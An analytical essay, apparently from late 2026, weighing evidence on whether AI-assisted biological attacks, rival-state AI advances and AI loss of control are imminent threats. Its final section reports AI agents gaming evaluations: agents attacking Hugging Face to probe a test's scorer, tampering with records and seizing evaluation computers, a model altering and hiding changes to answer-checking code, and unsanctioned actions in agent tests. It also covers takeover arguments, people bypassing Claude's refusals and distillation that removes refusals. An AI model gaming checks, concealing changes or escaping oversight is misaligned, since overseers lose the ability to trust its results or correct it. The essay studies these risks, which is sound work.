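The usual explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even past state programmes with large budgets struggled to pass such know-how from one team to another. If she is right, a chatbot that can explain every published method removes the easier obstacle, lack of information, but not the lack of practical skill.

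Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Handling liquids and keeping samples sterile take days or weeks to learn, and thousands of students learn them every year, whereas learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They think the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only the basic skills. The disagreement depends on whether they are right, which is hard to check in public because a convincing demonstration would also provide instructions for making a weapon.

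The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, a task many had assumed would depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

Another reply is that some participants failed because the AI gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task, which seemed to show that the rest had failed because of poor lab technique. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces, and then used those. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded.

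That figure may make novices look more capable than they are, since the people who chose correctly were probably the more able ones. Skill does matter, because most of those who had everything right on paper still failed in the lab. But the reanalysis changes the forecast, because some failures came from mistakes in the advice, which a better model can correct. Better models would do little if lack of practice had caused all the failures.

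### Trials with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial with these models might therefore find a larger effect, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using them. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected little from such a trial. After seeing the 2025 result, their median prediction for the AI group was 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030.

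The nearest substitute is a test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compared how much Beam, a new model, and Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The test involved few people, one pathogen and no laboratory work, and Beam's developer warned that the results were not statistically significant. Because it compared Beam with another AI model, it addressed whether releasing Beam would increase the risk, not whether AI helps novices at all.

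Tests suggest that AI models working alone still struggle to plan DNA work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 27 percent of tasks that asked for a complete plan for ordinary, harmless DNA work. It failed 14 of the 50 tasks even with ten attempts at each. The model rarely lacked basic knowledge, but it made errors that an experienced biologist would routinely catch. An expert therefore probably gets far more from such a model than a novice, who can't tell the good plans from the bad ones.

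OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, also ran an experiment in which GPT-5 refined a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of testing. AI may therefore be most helpful to people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it. Public evidence on this is scarce, and GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials now to measure how much AI helps experts. These studies all concern biology, and there is even less evidence on chemical weapons.

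### What a developer's rating means

In July 2025 OpenAI began to treat its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. The company defined that level as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the rating a precaution. Two months earlier, Anthropic had likewise released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

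Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses that had kept another Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts.

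*CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, lists such weaknesses as over-complicating plans and having trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. In one trial, no participant produced a plan that both drew heavily on the model and seemed credible in practice to expert graders.

The CB-2 judgement is close. In June 2026 Anthropic called it much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company updated the threshold two months later, so judgements from before and after the change may not be comparable. An outside review by MCNAIR observed that the assessment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human labour, which makes them hard for others to repeat.

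These ratings cover only what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, not how likely an attack is or when one might happen. A company that says "We cannot rule it out" acts as if the model has the capability until someone shows that it does not. That is sensible when a mistake could kill many people, but it means the rating reflects the consequences of being wrong as much as the evidence. Once a developer has a model at this level, most of its later models will be there too, so the rating will stay the same whether or not attacks occur.

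The ratings allow a rough check on Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate that models might soon supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic's CB-1 rating suggests he was about right on the direction and timing, but Amodei runs Anthropic, which rated its own models. It is also unproven that the models supply every step.

### How many people have tried?

Few groups have tried to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons, and most of those failed. Followers of the guru Rajneesh made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 by contaminating salad bars, but nobody died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who would not have needed a chatbot's help.

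The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most instructive case because it had nearly everything a terrorist group could want: money, premises, trained scientists and a leader set on mass killing. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but these attempts are not known to have killed anyone. The anthrax it sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 was a harmless strain. Its chemical attacks were deadlier. Sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, counting victims who died years later. Even the subway attack killed far fewer people than the cult had intended.

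Aum's record partly supports the sceptics. Its money and scientists were not enough, and much of what went wrong came from haste, secrecy and poor workmanship, which a chatbot can't easily fix. But some of the failures came from a lack of knowledge, and a competent adviser might have spotted them.

A low base rate also gives little indication of how a new tool will change it. Suppose, for illustration, that a capable group tries once a decade and one attempt in ten kills many people. That works out to one such attack a century, or a 0.5 percent chance of one in any six months. If AI tripled both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, such attacks would be nine times as frequent, or about one every 11 years. An attack in the next six months would still be very unlikely, with a chance of about 4 percent.

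A few recent cases show signs of intent. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes an alleged plot in India in which a doctor and others used chatbots and AI search tools to look up the toxin ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them. Anthropic also reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, and some of them got around its refusals. These cases are ambiguous because legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics.

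They do fit the view, which Digi24 attributes to several experts, that organisations that already have laboratories pose the more immediate risk. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise in such organisations rather than replacing it. Chan and colleagues add that a state gains less from AI in relative terms than a lone novice does, but that even a small gain may matter more when the state already has specialists and good equipment.

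### Which sense of "imminent" fits

The evidence supports the claim that AI will soon be able to help with a biological or chemical attack, but not that such an attack is near. Developers already act as if AI can help with known weapons. By the analysts' criteria, a mass-casualty attack using AI is plausible, but its timing is unknown. Tests have shown parts of the capability and the general steps are clear, but nobody has publicly identified a group that is about to take them.

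Parry and colleagues provide one of the few probability estimates for a specific period. They asked forecasters how likely it was that 2028 would see a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate and with or without AI, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent after the forecasters saw the trial's result. They would raise it to 0.7 percent if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The forecasters disagreed widely, and the middle half of the answers in the first survey ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. Smaller attacks are presumably more likely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 100 casualties, a thousandth of the deaths in the forecasters' question.

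The claim that time to act is short has a better basis, because defences are slow to build. Sella Nevo of RAND told the Hindustan Times, in *Silicon meets DNA*, that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now". Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Checks on DNA orders matter because they apply whichever AI model the buyer has used, whereas a company's filters cover only its own models. If open-weight models follow the most advanced models in biology as closely as they have on cyber tasks, those filters will delay access to dangerous capabilities by only months.

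## Do rival states' advances in AI create an imminent threat?

In this threat model, a rival state might use AI to spy more cheaply, steal or copy better models, speed up its military decisions, or gain a lead so large that no other country could resist it. Most public debate is about the United States and China. The spying and copying are already happening, but such a lead would depend on systems that nobody has built.

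Armed forces already use AI to sort surveillance images, and such software can shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. If both sides in a crisis rely on it, officers have less time to check whether an alarm is false. That is a reason to worry about accidental war, but it doesn't indicate when one might happen.

### Copying American models

In distillation, a developer prompts one AI model and trains another on its answers, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers often do this with their own models, for instance to make a small, cheap model from a large one. Someone copying another developer's model needs only an account and a great many questions, and gets an imitation rather than the original's weights.

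In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and had got round regional blocks through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". They advised American companies to watch for accounts that run day and night, and to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies could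 also quietly switch suspects to weaker models.

The accusation had been building for two years. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Toner told the senators that Anthropic later counted more than 16 million suspicious interactions from over 24,000 accounts and attributed them to three of the six companies. In April 2026 the White House made a similar accusation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The accusers are the Chinese companies' American competitors and the U.S. government, but several of them have described the same conduct, and it very probably happened.

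Some details of the advisory are less reliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so either the dates are wrong or the agencies meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work. DeepSeek has said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of that. The volume alone can't confirm or rule out the agencies' claim, because worked examples of reasoning can teach a model far more per token than ordinary web pages.

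The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, which means a probability of 55 to 80 percent if they were using the official American scale. The government could have known about it without ordering it.

Distillation threatens the leading developers' advantage more than it threatens national security. A company that depends on copying will usually trail the company it copies. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek estimated its own V4 model to be three to six months behind the frontier. To overtake the leaders, a Chinese company would need its own research and many chips, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make as many as Nvidia.

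Copying poses a more immediate danger because it spreads capabilities to everyone. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Whoever copies a model also chooses which answers to train on, so the copy need not refuse requests that the original would refuse. If this kind of copying works well, defenders gain less time when a company restricts its best models.

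Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief would have the original model at once. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. A Russian-speaking criminal group also attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed to get it, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

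### Spying with AI

The same report, published two days after the advisory, describes states and suspected state groups using Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The most serious case was a Russian espionage operation whose methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products could not detect it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. Anthropic is not the only source for this case, since Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods, hijacking hotel Wi-Fi, two months earlier.

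A three-person team based in China used Claude to gather public information on foreign directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with microwaves or lasers. The team wanted to identify the supplier of one component so that China could copy the weapon and develop defences against it. Anthropic did not report that the team succeeded. Another group, in Changsha, China, ran AI agents that found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in one month. It is hard to tell whom this group was working for, because two of its members were undergraduates and it focused its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China.

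Governments also used Claude to watch people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Iranian operators built a browser extension that collected the identities of social media users. A religious affairs intelligence office in China replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Other Chinese operators had Claude score posts by political sensitivity and flag people for what they called "control", according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The likely victims of such systems are mainly dissidents and believers, so these cases are stronger evidence of repression than of a threat to other states.

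Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can see only its own customers, so the report can't show how common this spying is. But the Russian case establishes that one state's AI-assisted espionage is already harming others. None of the spying required the best models, since Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation.

### RAND's five problems

The projections are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee a list of five national security problems, which he had drawn up with his RAND colleague Joel Predd.

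| Problem | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A state suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyber attack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace |
| Systemic shifts | AI changes what wins wars, for example by favouring those who search for targets over those who hide |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI guides amateurs through making dangerous weapons |
| Artificial entities | An AI system acts on its own, beyond human control |
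| Instability | The race for AGI raises tensions until someone strikes first |

Mitre presented these as problems to plan for. He called the emergence of AGI "plausible" and its pace uncertain, and gave no dates or probabilities. Empowered nonexperts belong to the misuse threat model and artificial entities to the loss-of-control model. Both could arise without rivalry between states.

Instability is the problem that depends least on future technology. Mitre pointed out that a government's decision to act would depend on its beliefs about a rival's capabilities and intentions, as well as on the capabilities themselves. A state could therefore attack a project that was years from success or would never have succeeded.

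### Sabotage before a rival succeeds

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed making use of this fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected any great power to sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence that the rival could use to dominate everyone else. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each can destroy the other.

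The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves with no people involved in the research. A state that started one might leap far ahead of its rivals or lose control of the result. Rivals could respond with covert sabotage, then open cyber attacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. The paper considers the threat of such attacks credible today because data centres for frontier models are large, hot and hard to put underground, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

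Hendrycks and colleagues described this as "preventive sabotage". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, called it "preemption" and compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. "Preventive" is the accurate word, because training a powerful model does not mean a state is about to attack. The proposal therefore depends on guesses about what a rival will do later, which is the usual weakness of preventive war.

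Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, so sabotage is self-defence. They argue that Russia, for instance, could never trust an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully. Here they assume the worst about intent because the capability would be so great. Their argument from loss of control is stronger, since a project that might escape its developers endangers other countries even if the developers mean no harm. Even so, they give no date for the danger. When they write that states would see such a project as an "imminent threat", they mean that the chance to stop it would soon be gone.

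The method also affects how objectionable the sabotage would be. Spoiling a training run with malware is much less serious than killing workers with a missile.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubted the threat of sabotage would deter any state, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, and so may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

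Suppose, for illustration, that success would be worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage would harm only the project, the state should give up only if it thinks sabotage has a better than 90 percent chance of working. If sabotage would also do 40 in other damage, a chance of about 64 percent is enough. So MAIM deters far better when the punishment goes beyond the project, but harsher punishment is also more likely to start a war.

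Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the policy is useful even against a state that won't stop. Such a state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes *Superintelligence Strategy*, objects that if protection made projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree not to harden their projects that far. But much of the security that would keep spies from stealing a model's weights would also keep saboteurs out.

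The critics also disagreed with Hendrycks and Khoja about how quickly AI could advance. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, could let the leader leap ahead. David Abecassis objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond, and they answered that most projections put it at months to years. Both answers can be right only if the recursion is fast enough to leave a close rival behind but slow enough for that rival to notice and sabotage it, and nobody knows whether such a speed is likely.

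Rehman and colleagues, and separately Jason Ross Arnold, worried that states could make mistakes because they may know little about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that bad intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but under a doctrine of sabotage, bad intelligence could also trigger an act of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to reduce the danger through inspections and by making clear beforehand what would provoke them.

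By the criteria analysts use for other threats, a conflict that begins with sabotage is plausible but has no estimated date. The main states are known and already have the means. Nobody has publicly shown that any of them is preparing such an attack, and neither Mitre nor Hendrycks and colleagues estimate its probability.

### One premise, opposite policies

The Trump administration agrees that a rival's AI is dangerous, and concludes that the United States must not slow down. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order that treated AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

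Abiri starts from the same rivalry and argues that racing makes every country less safe. He says the case for deregulation depends on three claims, all of which he rejects: that a lead will last, that safety rules slow developers down a great deal, and that speed improves security overall. His main evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

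That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it ends in early 2025 and a two percent difference in score could represent a few weeks of work or a year. The distillation advisory supports Abiri better, because it describes a way to lose a lead through the product itself. But the administration can use the same fact to argue that, if the lead is only a few months, a rule that delays American companies by that long could eliminate it.

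Abiri addresses whether rules slow developers down by citing companies that say clear rules help them. He also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Neither example settles whether rules would slow AI developers. A requirement to report an accident barely slows a developer, while a limit on the computing power used in training could prevent it from building a whole generation of models. People who argue about "regulation" in general overlook this difference. The third condition depends on what a country could do with a short lead.

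### What is a lead of a few months worth?

Being first to develop a better AI model probably doesn't matter much for most military purposes. Mitre told the senators that, historically, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but by 1940 Germany had worked out how to use them best. An army that gets a better model still has to connect it to its weapons, test it, retrain its officers and change its plans.

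Suppose country A gets a new kind of AI six months before country B, but A's forces take four years to absorb it and B's take three. B's forces will be ready six months before A's. Speeding up procurement and training would help A more than extending its research lead by another few months. A rival's new model is therefore a poor sign that its army is about to become more dangerous.

Cyber operations are the main exception. A small team can start using a better hacking model within days, without waiting for the rest of the armed forces, and a six-month lead could be long enough to get into many networks. But to turn that access into a decisive victory, the attacker would have to disable enough of the victim's systems at once, keep them disabled, and prevent retaliation by other means. A nuclear power would still have its missiles, including those on submarines at sea.

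Hendrycks and Khoja believe superintelligence might remove even that protection, through better missile defences or weapons that nobody has thought of. Some people in the AI industry also fear that a short lead could become permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI. If he is right, a six-month lead could matter enormously, even if militaries are slow to adopt AI.

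The prospect of a decisive lead is the weakest part of the case for calling a rival's AI an imminent threat. AI would have to succeed at recursively improving itself, the resulting advantage would have to grow faster than other states could copy it, and weapons would have to be built and fielded before anyone interfered. Hendrycks and colleagues have at least named one indicator in advance, AI research with no people involved. But most of the other steps are assumptions, so a decisive lead is a speculative threat by the analysts' criteria, even though the states that might seek one are real and already spying on each other.

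## Is loss of control over AI systems imminent?

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, has made the fullest recent case that loss of control is imminent. In the first of three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which he called his most important sentence. He also saw "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months". Christiano helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots possible, and he led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

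### The argument for a takeover

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that people make now, and nobody can stop them. Even a president would be as powerless to stop them as one citizen would be to stop the US military. He thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

His argument has three premises:

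1. Developers train AI models by rewarding high scores. The resulting models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get those scores. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly.
2. AI is starting to automate AI research. If each improvement speeds up the next, far more capable systems could arrive within a year or two, and there could soon be billions of them, thinking much faster than people.
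3. Such systems could overpower human institutions through hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

The conclusion also needs a link between the first premise and the third, because cheating on a test is very different from seizing power. In *The loss of control of AI*, the AI researcher Michael Cohen (2026) argues that a system trained to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward if it can do so confidently, which would require stopping people from interfering. Cohen lists several remedies, such as training a system to imitate people or to consider only the near future. All of them seem to make the system less capable, so a company that adopted them would fall behind competitors that did not.

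### How firm are the numbers?

Christiano said that he had no quantitative model of a takeover and no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events that would give a base rate. He said any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion", though he has given several himself. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel recorded Christiano's fairly long timelines in 2023 in *Paul Christiano*. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) gives his estimates from September 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the latest ones in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

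| When | What he was estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Arrival of extremely powerful AI | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
| November 2026 | Takeover, if companies build AI as fast as they can | "Something like a coin flip", with no period |
| November 2026 | Loss of control within a year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
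| November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 |

The September figures imply that the risk rises after the first year. If the chance is 4 percent in the first year and 15 percent over three, it must average about 6 percent in each of the other two. In November, Christiano was only saying whether the chance was closer to 1 percent or 10 percent, and 4 percent was already closer to 10 in terms of ratios. The November figure therefore need not mean that his estimate had risen sharply.

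His estimates are also roughly consistent. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence, multiplied by a 50 percent chance that it takes over, gives about 17 percent, and he told Patel that the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10 percent if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them much. But the 17 percent is calculated from two opinions, not measured, and a superintelligence that arrived in the eleventh month would have little time to take over within the year.

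Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which implies a much higher long-run figure. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so AI could rank first only if it had at least a 20 percent chance of killing a typical listener.

Christiano also gave similar time frames for two different claims. At a press briefing in October, he saw a real chance that within six to 18 months there would be AI systems that people would struggle to defeat "if they wanted to escape human control", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. That claim is about how soon systems could have this capability. In the lectures, he put the risk of an actual takeover in almost the same period, but that harm also requires the systems to try to take over.

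### What the 2026 incidents show

The attack on Hugging Face is Christiano's main example for the first premise. METR published an investigation of it on 26 August 2026 and counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorised. METR thought they attacked more to find out how the test's scorer worked than to steal the answers. According to Christiano, the agents also tampered with records and gained control of the computers running their evaluation.

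He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The introduction to the published lectures gives two main differences: the agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. These differences are large, because a group of agents that wants a good mark may have no further use for a computer once it has the mark, whereas one that wants to stay in control has to keep defending itself.

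In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. If each occurred in a different run, that is about 16 percent of runs, and a sample of this size is consistent with a true rate of 10 to 23 percent. The count shows that such behaviour is common enough to measure. But an unsanctioned action is anything the agent lacked permission to do, which could be trivial, so the rate is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

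Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber security tests. These break-ins are more serious than simulated ones. They are weaker evidence that the models had aims of their own, because Anthropic had set them hacking tasks and they attacked the wrong targets.

Christiano told reporters that the incidents so far had caused "very small-scale harms". He worries that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems, trained on a wider range of tasks, might cause irreversible harm. In the lectures he said that recent events were roughly what one might expect to see "shortly before something really bad were to happen".

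The weight of any indicator also depends on how often it would appear if nothing bad were coming. Suppose the estimated chance of a takeover within a year was 4 percent before the incidents, and that incidents like these would occur 90 percent of the time before a takeover. If they would also occur 60 percent of the time when no takeover was coming, they raise the estimate to about 6 percent, but if that rate were 10 percent, they would raise it to about 27 percent. All these inputs except the 4 percent are invented. The higher rate seems more plausible, because companies now run huge numbers of agents on tests that reward results, often with safeguards removed, and some agents would cheat even if no model ever sought power.

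### Can a system without a declared aim have intent?

Intent is the hardest part of the analysts' formula to apply to AI systems. Analysts can study a government's statements or spy on it, but an AI system publishes no statement of its aims, and its developer wants it to be harmless. Analysts who scored its intent as zero for those reasons would have ignored the agents that attacked Hugging Face until the attack happened.

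METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, uses the same formula in different words, sorting the danger from agents inside AI companies into means, motive and opportunity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. On motive, *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) considers why a model might grab extra computing power. That question is narrower and more useful than whether a model is hostile, since a model could take computing power simply to finish its work.

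Analysts could use three kinds of evidence in place of intent. One is the incentive that training creates, as in Cohen's argument. Analysts can study it before a model does anything wrong, but it shows only which behaviour training favours. Many people have an incentive to cheat on their taxes and do not, and a model may likewise never learn the behaviour that would maximise its reward.

Another is a measured tendency, such as the Institute's count of unsanctioned actions. This comes closest to the statistics safety engineers use for machines, and it requires no theory of a model's goals. But a tendency measured in one setting may not carry over to another. A capable system would also have reason to attempt a takeover only when it was likely to succeed, so a clean record in thousands of small tests would be weak evidence of what it would do in that situation.

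Concealment is more telling than either. Nate Soares, a researcher who expects superintelligence to be disastrous, described one example to the political scientist Yascha Mounk. Users asked a model to solve a programming problem, and it instead altered the program that checks the answer. When they objected, it admitted the mistake, then altered the checks again and hid the change. Soares concluded that the model "in some sense knows what its users want it to do" and does something else anyway. Hiding a change is good evidence that the model can predict the users' objection. But a model may learn to hide changes during training simply because visible ones lower its score, so the behavior doesn't establish a lasting aim.

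Investigators can often read the reasoning that led to an AI system's action, an advantage that spies do not have. This advantage may not last. BetaKit reports that Christiano expects people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will rely on AI to review other AI. Models can also disguise what they are doing.

Opportunity is the easiest of the three to assess. An AI company's own AI agents already have access to its code and computers, whereas a foreign spy would first have to gain it. The more research the company delegates to these agents, the more opportunity they have.

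### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The claim that harm could come within a year depends mostly on the second premise. Today's models have not shown that they could overpower a government, so the claim requires much more capable models to be developed quickly.

Until the autumn the evidence was mixed. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. But the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible because even if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the feedback loops from better AI to faster research were not yet strong enough.

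In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was low and judged that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of the work itself.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was less precise, and it would not have been surprised if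 the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, AI's help added about 70 percent to Anthropic's earlier pace and other changes added about 20 percent, so without AI the company would be moving at roughly 1.2 times that pace.

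This finding supersedes the earlier one of no doubling and is the best evidence for Christiano's second premise. The organisation behind it takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. There are still several reasons for caution.

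- **The tasks.** The scores come from work that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's caveat that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much.
- **The baseline.** METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.
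- **The models.** The result depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. From the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace.
- **The redactions.** METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement on trust.

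Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as necessary to avoid showing other developers how to go faster. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also cited METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Anthropic was then about to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in looking both fast and careful.

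Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls. Users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

### From faster to runaway

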